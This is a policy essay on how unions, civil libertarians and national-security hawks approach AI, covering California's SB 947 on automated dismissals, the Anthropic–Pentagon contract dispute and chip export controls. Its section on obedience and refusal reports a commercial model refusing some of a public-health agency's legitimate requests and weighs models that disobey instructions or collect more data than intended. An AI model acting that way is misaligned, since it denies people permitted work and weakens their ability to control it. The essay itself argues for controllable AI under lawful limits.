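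Its successor, SB 947, dropped both provisions, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Starting in July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state has such a ban.

Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer for low output. If the company relies primarily on that recommendation, it must direct a person to corroborate it. The company may not use the recommendation if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. If the company fires the packer, it must give him a written notice stating that it relied primarily on software, that a human reviewed the decision, and whom he can contact. He can also ask for a description of the data about him. None of these duties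 applies if the company treats the software as one minor factor among several.

The packer would struggle to prove how much weight the company gave the software. Under the law, once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

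CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows what else the unions gave up to get the bill signed. In June the bill still required a human reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile evidence. The final version lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the recommendation. The June bill also covered independent contractors, including drivers whom an app locks out of work, but the law covers only employees. Uber and Lyft had opposed the bill. Legislators also removed a ban on predicting workers' behaviour to make employment decisions, and left a narrower ban on predicting and punishing the exercise of legal rights.

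The weaker review matters because a human already takes part in most of these decisions. Supporters of the bill, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cited a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 percent of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers, or about 12 percent of all surveyed, let it make decisions without human input. For the other managers who used AI, a ban on relying solely on software changes little, so the bill's effect depends on how serious the review has to be. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed even this version, arguing that compliance would be expensive, that any misstep would bring lawsuits, and that the bill would discourage tools that could reduce bias in personnel decisions.

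Newsom signed several other union bills that day. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes SB 951, which requires employers to include information about AI in advance notices of mass layoffs if automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses. Another law restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) also lists AB 1979, which keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals, and an earlier law requiring public school employees to be people.

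Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that Newsom vetoed a bill to protect nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI, and another that would have given public-sector unions 45 days' notice before an employer bought or introduced AI affecting their members. California thus accepted rules about who makes a decision but rejected two bills that would have given workers more power against their employers. By the unions' own argument, the rejected bills addressed the problem more directly. A nurse who is legally the decision-maker may still hesitate to overrule the software if her hospital can punish her for complaining about it.

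In 2025 the Teamsters backed a Massachusetts bill to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, able to intervene during the ride, which would effectively ban driverless taxis. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* quotes the bill's sponsor as wanting rules that keep people "safe and employed". The union's interest resembles that of the bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's account, except that the Teamsters state theirs openly. If driverless cars proved safer without an operator, the jobs argument would be the only one left. Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation disputes that argument, saying that progress often comes from technologies that replace workers, as with elevator operators, and that unions should press for better help for people who lose their jobs.

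### What union households told the pollsters

In May 2026 the AFL-CIO released a poll by David Binder Research. People's World gives the sample as 1,164 registered voters in mid-April, including an oversample of 364 union members, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. (Pollsters oversample a small group to analyse it separately.) The most popular protection, supported by 95 percent, was requiring a human to make the final decision on issues that affect individual workers and their employment. Strengthening union contracts was among the least popular, though 75 percent approved.

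The federation's press release, *New Polling*, combines the Binder poll with focus groups and surveys by another firm, Data for Progress, so the results are easy to confuse. Data for Progress found that 79 percent supported human oversight, according to The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*. Both polls found large majorities, but the 16-point difference suggests that the precise figure depends on the wording. Neither question made respondents weigh human review against its cost.

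Only 7 percent of people currently in work said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors them, while 70 percent said their employer had not. The AFL-CIO presents this as a failure of disclosure, and 94 percent said workers should know about such monitoring. But some of those who reported no disclosure may work for employers that don't use AI to monitor anyone and so have nothing to disclose. The figures therefore don't show how common secret monitoring is.

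The pollsters also compared two ways of presenting the issue, as one of privacy or one of freedom. Independents responded far better to privacy (+61 to +22), and Latino voters responded better to freedom (+70 to +46). Union households scored +62 and +61, a difference well within the margin of error of about five points for a sample of 364 people. These are presumably net scores, meaning favourable answers minus unfavourable ones.

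Both arguments use the language of civil libertarians. Union households seem to respond strongly to these arguments, which would make it easier for unions to explain to members an alliance with civil libertarians on workplace surveillance. The press release gives no comparable score for an argument about jobs, so it is unclear whether arguments about privacy and freedom persuade union households more than the unions' usual message does.

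A union paid for this research and had an interest in the results, including the finding that voters trust unions on AI more than they trust either party. A separate CBS News poll (2026) supports part of the unions' diagnosis. It found that 78 percent of adults thought AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers. But 68 percent thought the companies were trying to make people's tasks easier, so many respondents must have believed both.

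An average for union households can also hide large differences among union members. *The Varied Voice of Labor* (2025), based on a survey of 3,000 workers, warns against treating them as a unified bloc, because their politics vary by union, sector and background. Electricians and screenwriters, for example, stand to gain and lose quite different things from AI.

### The letter to Congress

In 2026, the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups sent Congress a letter that is more cautious than the state campaigns. They ask for a federal baseline of protection centered on workers' rights and livelihoods, and they want states to remain free to go further. They praise bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor-market data without naming any. They also urge House Democrats' new AI commission to listen to members who know about labor protections. In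 much of the rest of the letter, they attack the Trump administration for trying to block state laws while offering no federal alternative.

Nothing in the letter is specific to frontier models. The signers do not ask for pre-release testing, outside audits, incident reports or an off switch. They come closest when they cite a poll in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favoured keeping existing rules for AI security, but they use the figures to argue against deregulation in general.

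The Future of Life Institute signed the letter after it had gone to Congress, so its signature did not change the demands. It probably signed because a broad federal ban on state regulation could remove a state's rules on frontier models along with its rules on robot bosses, which gives people who care about only one of these a reason to defend both. This is an agreement of the kind Sunstein describes, and it is narrow. If Congress offered to protect state labor laws but override state laws on frontier models, the letter would give the unions no reason to refuse.

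### Data centers and a share of the proceeds

At the AFL-CIO's June 2026 convention in Minneapolis, speakers under a banner reading "AI should work for us" denounced digital replicas of performers and software used to spy on workers. Delegates easily passed a resolution telling elected leaders that they could stand with "Big Tech's drive to maximize profits at all cost" or with working people, but not both.

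Part of the labor movement shares a financial interest with AI companies in building data centers. The building trades see them as a source of well-paid construction jobs, which are funded by the same investment that the resolution condemns. Axios reports that union leaders made clear they did not support the moratorium on data center construction that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, argued that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities need them. Because advanced AI requires enormous computing power, halting construction would also be one of the more direct ways to slow its development.

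Unions also want a share of the gains from AI, which makes it harder to persuade them to oppose powerful AI as such. Bloomberg Law's *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (2023) reports that in August 2023, during the Hollywood strikes, Shuler demanded that "the benefits and wealth created are shared by all of us". According to People's World, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA has since won royalties for the repeated use of performers' digital likenesses and then, in a tentative agreement of May 2026, a promise that studios would use synthetic characters only if these "bring unique value to a production". Such clauses allow studios to use the technology, subject to conditions and payment.

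Not every union would accept that bargain. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools That Supplement Workers* (2026) opposes tools that replace workers, so even a generous royalty would not satisfy the council. But a union that took the bargain could tolerate very capable AI, including AI that worries safety researchers, as long as its members were paid, even though a fair contract does nothing to make a model controllable.

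### Does a human reviewer provide oversight?

Human-decision rules require a person to decide what to do with a system's output before it affects someone's life. Technical oversight also requires that people understand how the system behaves and be able to stop it. The difference is already visible with fairly simple software.

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the National Labor Relations Board in a letter that the company's system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". After the letter became public, Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said supervisors could override the system. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) uses the episode to question whether a decision is meaningfully human when someone checks a machine's conclusion against the machine's own numbers.

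Suppose a packer's scanner loses its connection for twenty minutes and the system records him as idle. A reviewer who checks only the log will see twenty idle minutes and confirm the recommendation, whereas an independent investigator would ask the packer what happened. SB 947 allows a review of the log alone, though employers' lawyers may push their clients to investigate independently. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells companies that a manager will need to look at evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The statute lists these only as examples of what supporting information "may include".

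Reviewers also have reasons to approve everything. A manager with forty cases to review in a morning has only a few minutes for each, and she may have to justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it. The law sets no minimum time for a review and does not require employers to report how often reviewers reject the output. An inspector could test whether reviewers are really checking the output by adding cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many are approved.

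Even an excellent reviewer has little power over the system as a whole. She can save one packer's job, but the software keeps scoring everyone else, and because she sees only the workers it flags, she never learns whom it overlooked. SB 947 is also written for software that issues a score, classification or recommendation, which a person can then accept or reject. An AI agent that runs a company's servers takes a long series of actions, few of which look like decisions that need approval. Requiring a human to approve each one would either stop the work or lead people to approve many actions without reading them.

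The Teamsters' safety operator comes closer to technical oversight, because she can stop the vehicle. This works only if she can see the road, recognise danger and act in time. Those conditions would be hard to meet for a frontier model whose operators cannot follow what it is doing.

Other union demands would carry over better. Tests during use can reveal faults that no single case would show. If nurses can override software without punishment and report each override, a hospital will learn that the system is bad before it injures many patients. A union can also protect a reviewer who keeps rejecting a system, protection that a manager reviewing her own company's software usually lacks. The same protections would help a safety engineer at an AI company who wanted to delay a release, but she would also need access to the model and the authority to halt its release, neither of which is among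 the demands in the AFL-CIO's principles.

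## Civil libertarians: AI as an instrument of surveillance and coercion

Civil libertarians are more concerned with the government, and the companies that supply its tools, than with the employers that unions deal with. An employer can fire people, but the government can also search, deport or imprison them.

Civil libertarians argue that much of Americans' privacy has depended on the difficulty of invading it. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), pointed out that before smartphones, tracking one person took a great deal of work, and nobody could go back and collect her past movements. A police department with ten detectives therefore had to choose whom to follow. Phones and websites now record those movements, and AI can read and combine the records. Officials don't need probable cause to begin this kind of analysis.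 In Guariglia's example, a language model infers that someone belongs to a particular mosque from visits to its website, reactions to its social media posts and the location of a phone during prayers.

Civil libertarians also worry about how officials use AI to make decisions. In a court brief, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT say that Customs and Border Protection uses a predictive program to analyse drivers' travel patterns and flag "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. A driver who doesn't know which pattern was flagged cannot explain it. Guariglia warns that officials short of time or interest will "rubber-stamp" the software's results, and that secrecy hides its mistakes from the public.

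Civil libertarians worry most about what people with power over others can do with AI that works. Police have wrongly arrested at least 12 Americans after face-recognition software misidentified them, but software that never made a mistake would let police identify everyone at a protest.

### The data-broker loophole

Government agencies can buy information that they would need a warrant to demand. The ACLU and CDT describe how the trade works. The company X-Mode paid developers to put its code into their phone apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. The code sent users' locations to X-Mode, which sold them to customers in the American military. Other brokers combine data from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records into profiles of individuals. U.S. Special Operations Command bought access to a product called Locate X, whose users can draw a shape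 on a map, see the phones inside it, and trace where else one of them has been.

The FBI needs a warrant to demand a week of a person's location history from a phone company, under the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also restricts what agencies can demand from communications and computing companies. But the act does not cover data brokers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency regards *Carpenter* as a narrow decision that does not address purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has suggested that the seller's consent may be enough, even though the person who carried the phone did not consent.

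The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from Americans' phones for two and a half years. To search the data, analysts needed permission from officials inside the agency but not from a judge.

Purchased location data often comes without names or phone numbers, which used to give people some protection, though never complete. A phone that is at one house most nights and at one dental practice most weekdays probably belongs to someone who lives in the house and works at the practice. A federal appeals court has observed that a few points of location history are almost always enough to identify a person. An analyst might identify one phone's owner this way in an afternoon. ACLU and CDT argue that AI can match names to phones across a whole dataset, then add browsing records and social media posts. They are describing a capability rather than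 a known operation, but agencies already buy the data, and immigration authorities already use AI to choose whom to investigate.

A promise to use AI only lawfully therefore rules out very little. The ACLU and CDT add that officials have stretched the laws that do exist. After the September 11 attacks, Congress let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign-intelligence investigations. Officials secretly interpreted that to include records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States, and collected them for nearly a decade.

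### Three kinds of civil libertarian

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has more than 1.5 million members, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) particularly emphasize the harm surveillance does to immigrants and to racial and religious minorities. They expect AI to automate watchlists, border searches and immigration vetting, which already burden these groups most. Their concern about discrimination makes them natural partners for labor, and CDT signed the unions' letter to Congress.

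EFF defends people's freedom to build and use technology as well as their privacy and free expression. Guariglia therefore considers a general-purpose model that compiles everything available about citizens a serious threat to privacy, but a specialised model that helps blind people use a website or looks for flaws in critical infrastructure much less of one. He asked Congress for laws that address real risks without threatening technological development.

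The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which defends free speech, start from the principle that state power should be limited. They distrust regulators who tell companies what their models may generate for much the same reason that they distrust police who want to read people's messages.

EFF, Cato and FIRE nevertheless made a joint argument in court in 2026. As EFF summarises it, building a language model involves many expressive choices that the First Amendment protects, so a government that forces a company to remove its model's guardrails is compelling it to express something different. Companies could also use this argument against safety laws. If an order to remove a guardrail compels speech, a company could say the same about an order to add one, or about a licensing scheme that required one before release. That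 might suit Cato, but it is more awkward for groups that want the law to stop AI systems from discriminating.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That brief arose from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The Pentagon knew about the limits when it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance,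 and when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

That autumn, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense), ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

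Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it as a danger to government systems. Or he might treat Claude as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply it without restrictions.

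Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth then made formal designations under two laws, relying largely on a four-page memorandum by his under secretary Emil Michael. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also complained that the company had questioned Claude's use in one operation and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day the company received its notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

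Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the laws must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The government's strongest argument in both cases was that Anthropic could quietly build its own moral and policy judgments into future versions of Claude, because it trains every replacement, even though it cannot change or shut down a version that the Pentagon has already installed.

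Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The law at issue in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

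The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one on 25 September. Its case arose under a 2018 law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He rejected the retaliation claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

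The two courts disagreed about motive, and the record has evidence for both views. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, and Anthropic could apparently have avoided the threat by accepting the term. But the same restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody called the company a supply-chain risk until the quarrel became public. Government lawyers later argued that the company might alter its model whatever contract it signed, which makes its refusal of the term a less convincing explanation for the punishment.

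The D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but it leaves Lin's ruling in place because it concerns a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending in November.

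### Defending a company without relying on it

Many kinds of groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the ACLU with CDT, and from FIRE, EFF and Cato with two other groups. It also lists briefs from Catholic moral theologians, former secretaries of the armed services, and investors joined by the American Federation of Teachers. Religious leaders addressed autonomous weapons, the subject of the second of Anthropic's two limits, in a letter to Congress that April.

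The civil-liberties groups did not want privacy to depend on Anthropic, however. EFF complained that technology giants and the government were using contract negotiations to decide how much privacy people have, although neither side has a good record on civil liberties. The dispute supports this complaint. Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its own terms. One company's refusal also protects nobody if another accepts the work, and Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei himself said in an interview that limiting the government's use of bulk data was "Congress's job".

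They still defended the company's right to refuse, because a government that can ruin one supplier for saying no will hear fewer objections from the others. The public also learned from the dispute that the Pentagon insisted on keeping every lawful use open, which secret contracts would not have revealed. Patrick Toomey, a national-security lawyer at the ACLU, said in a statement from the group that Anthropic had been right to speak out but that Congress "also must step up".

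Thayer (2026) disagrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over its lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be certain what the technology will do. This is a serious argument about democratic authority as well as military convenience, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Civil libertarians would answer that voters cannot judge a surveillance program they don't know about.

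### What they ask of Congress

Their most specific demand is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would forbid the government to buy personal data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. For example, an agency that wanted a year of somebody's location data would have to get a warrant instead of buying the data from a broker. The House passed the bill in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not.

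Guariglia urged Congress to enact it when he testified on 4 June 2026. The hearing was about frontier models and critical infrastructure security, but he said EFF's opposition to mass surveillance with generative AI was the baseline for his other recommendations. He asked for enforceable limits on government spying and meaningful judicial oversight. He also wanted a law on classified information, because the executive branch now decides largely by itself what Congress and the public may know. He said Congress has to step in when the military tries to override guardrails that companies insist on.

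A right to appeal is useless to a person who never learns that software flagged her. Anthropic had a similar complaint in its own case, because the Pentagon penalized the company before hearing its answer. Lin found this unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit excused it on grounds of urgency. Anthropic at least received a letter and could afford lawyers, whereas a driver whom an agent stops because of a secret travel score may get no notice and have no money for a lawyer.

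Some of Guariglia's advice would also appeal to people who worry about foreign attackers. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret in order to exploit them. The National Security Agency did this with EternalBlue, a hacking tool that hostile actors later obtained and used. AI makes such flaws easier to find, so others are more likely to discover the ones an agency is hiding, and Guariglia concluded that the government should disclose flaws and help to fix them. He also criticised the Pentagon for deploying AI models without the rigorous testing that earlier administrations carried out. He was calling for tests before the government uses a model, which is different from requiring tests before a company releases one.

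### Obedience and refusal

If an official asks an AI model to name everyone in a city who opposes the government and rank them by influence, a model aligned with the official will do it well. In the past, the official would have needed many analysts, and one of them might have refused, resigned or talked to a reporter, as Edward Snowden did about the NSA's collection of phone records. An obedient model removes that obstacle, so civil libertarians may value a refusal that a general or a safety engineer would consider a malfunction.

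But a company and a model refuse in different ways. Anthropic stated its limits in a contract, so the Pentagon could read them, dispute them and hire another company. A model refuses because of its training, and may do so in cases its makers did not foresee. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's requests. Nobody had meant to obstruct public health, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a user refused in this way gets no more of a hearing than a person subject to the automated decisions that civil libertarians condemn.

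The consequences could be worse in a war. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important military operations to fail. At the hearing in May he had called the model "still unpredictable", and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their observation is fair, but it applies to every supplier's models, and it is also a reason not to let such a model decide whom to put under surveillance.

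The best reply to those who value refusal is that an uncontrollable model protects nobody's rights. Judges protect people by ordering officials to do things such as end a program or delete a file, and those orders are worthless if the officials cannot make their software comply. A model that would disobey an illegal request for a list of dissidents might also disobey a legal instruction to destroy one. It might even gather more information than anyone wanted. Amodei's case against using Claude for mass surveillance included the risk of collecting more about Americans "than the user intended", which is a failure of alignment.

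Civil libertarians therefore need AI that people can control, and laws that limit how those people use it. A model that openly refuses a short, published list of uses could meet both needs if its operators can predict the refusals and a lawful process can change the list. Secret law is harder to deal with. The officials who collected the nation's phone records believed, or at least claimed, that they were acting lawfully, and a model that accepted every lawful instruction would have helped them for nearly a decade.

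## National-security hawks: AI as a source of military power and a contest with China

Civil libertarians fear what the American government could do with obedient AI, while national-security hawks are more afraid of what the Chinese government could do with it. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute think tank, warned in June in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026) that AI lets governments track or coerce particular people through their voices, locations, purchases and medical records. An EFF analyst had given a House subcommittee a similar warning a week earlier and asked for limits on American agencies. Feith instead asked whether AI would serve constitutional governments or Beijing, which might use it to remove the last restraints on its power and then sell the system abroad.

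Feith cites two recent military examples. On the first night of its 12-day war with Iran in 2025, Israel struck dozens of military and nuclear leaders individually, and Ukraine sent autonomous drones against strategic aircraft deep inside Russia. He expects countries that master this kind of warfare to have enormous advantages, and he expects AI to drive economic growth as well. If he is right, the worst outcome is that China takes the lead, whether on its own or with technology that American companies built.

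Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, said on 3 December that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Scott assumed that someone would control it, which people who worry about loss of control doubt. Feith did not raise the possibility of losing control in his testimony.

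Pollsters can identify churchgoers and union households, but no survey identifies national-security hawks as a separate group. According to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), 57 percent of Americans favour strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips, but the hawks draw their strength mainly from former officials, think-tank fellows and members of Congress.

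### From chips to capability

Developers train a model by running huge quantities of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. This takes thousands of specialised chips working together, and their combined processing capacity is called computing power, or compute. A company with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Feith grants that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a determined government. But he considers compute the decisive factor, and the United States and its allies have far more of it.

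By the figures he cites, Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times more powerful than the best from its Chinese rival Huawei, and the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. The gap in quantity is larger. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000.

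Huawei cannot easily catch up because it lacks the machines to make the most advanced chips. Those chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits with very short-wavelength light, and the Netherlands has worked with the United States since 2019 to keep that equipment out of China. Chinese companies still have older deep ultraviolet machines, which can make capable but less efficient chips.

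A Chinese developer that wants more compute than this can buy smuggled chips. Feith cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips to China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips through Malaysia.

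The developer can also rent chips through a cloud service, which lets engineers in China train a model on hardware in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or Virginia. Traditional export law controls objects that cross borders, and in this case no object crosses one. Some Chinese companies apparently had an even easier method. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule in May 2025, their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Trump had said China could not have. The Commerce Department did not issue guidance against this until 31 May 2026.

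Distillation is another way around the chip shortage. The developer sends a powerful American model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This gives the developer's model some of the original's capability without the compute that went into the original. Chip controls do little to prevent this because sending questions to a model doesn't require restricted chips.

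Feith treats the smuggling, Beijing's protests and Chinese executives' complaints about shortages as signs that the controls are "biting". These signs show that Chinese companies want more American chips than they can easily get, but not how far the shortage has held back Chinese models. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) presents the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that roughly matched an American rival, as a dilemma for the hawks. Either DeepSeek managed without restricted chips, which would mean that controls cannot stop Chinese progress, or it obtained them, which would mean that the controls had failed.

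Three conservative groups wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026) that China had reportedly trained a later model, Kimi K3, on restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly on Chinese soil. If so, the hawks are right that advanced chips matter, but the existing rules did not keep those chips out of China. The groups used the case to argue for stronger laws.

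### The June letter and its five requests

On 17 June 2026, 22 experts, advocates and former officials asked the leaders of Congress to close these gaps. Feith signed their letter, FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), as did a retired rear admiral, a policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation and a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. FDD Action, which organised the letter, lobbies for an assertive foreign policy, but the heads of two AI safety campaign groups also signed. One of the groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had published the religious leaders' letter against autonomous weapons two months earlier.

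The signers wanted all five measures in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside it has a much better chance of passing than one on its own. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting on which measures the package included by 4 December.

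| Bill | Main requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips | In the planned defence package |
| Remote Access Security Act | Controls on computing power that Chinese companies rent through the cloud | Outside the package as a separate bill, but the AI OVERWATCH Act had gained language on remote access |
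| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | In the planned defence package |
| MATCH Act | Allies to align their controls on chip-making machines within 150 days | In the planned defence package, after negotiators softened it |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identification of foreign actors who distil American models, and warnings to the models' owners | Outside the package |

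The AI OVERWATCH Act follows the procedure for foreign military sales, in which Congress can review a deal before it goes through. It would constrain the president as much as China. Trump's administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July, and approved the more powerful H200 in December. Hawks in the president's party therefore want Congress to have a say. FDD Action (2026) lists Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren as the bill's lead sponsors in the Senate.

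Under the Chip Security Act, an exporter would need a way to verify a chip's location. One method is to time the chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, calls location verification a proven technology that needs no hardware changes. Legislators have been more careful, and Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would begin with a government assessment of which mechanisms could make verification reliable. Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese company remotely renting a chip in Singapore, so the signers also asked for controls on remote access.

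The MATCH Act depends on other countries because Dutch and Japanese suppliers can sell China some of the equipment that American toolmakers are already restricted from selling, and they take the business when Americans withdraw. The Dutch company ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier version of the bill would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The negotiated version would let them do so with American permission.

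The signers asked for sanctions and other penalties severe enough to outweigh the benefits of distillation. Feith describes a milder bill that would mainly identify the culprits and share information about them. Either approach would be hard to enforce, since a developer can spread its questions over thousands of accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

### Two attempts at the defence bill

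MacKenzie, in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, describes a letter supporting an earlier measure, the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate had put into its 2025 defence bill. The act would have made chip sellers fill orders from American customers before selling advanced AI chips to countries of concern. Feith signed the letter, as did Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Oren Cass, the founder of the conservative group American Compass. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that laboratories everywhere were short of compute and that American ones should be served first.

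Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act with the White House's backing, and Congress removed it from the final bill. The act would have slowed Chinese developers by giving more chips to American ones, but the American developers could then have trained more powerful models sooner, so its effects would have been mixed for anyone worried about frontier models.

In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2, the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 and the MATCH Act by 36 to 8. Senator Jim Banks' office reported in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) that by July all three were due to enter the Senate's defence bill through a package of amendments. Semafor (2026) reported in August that the White House opposed them. Opposition also came from the right, with Tiahrt (2026) urging legislators in November, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, not to harm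 the chip industry. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October.

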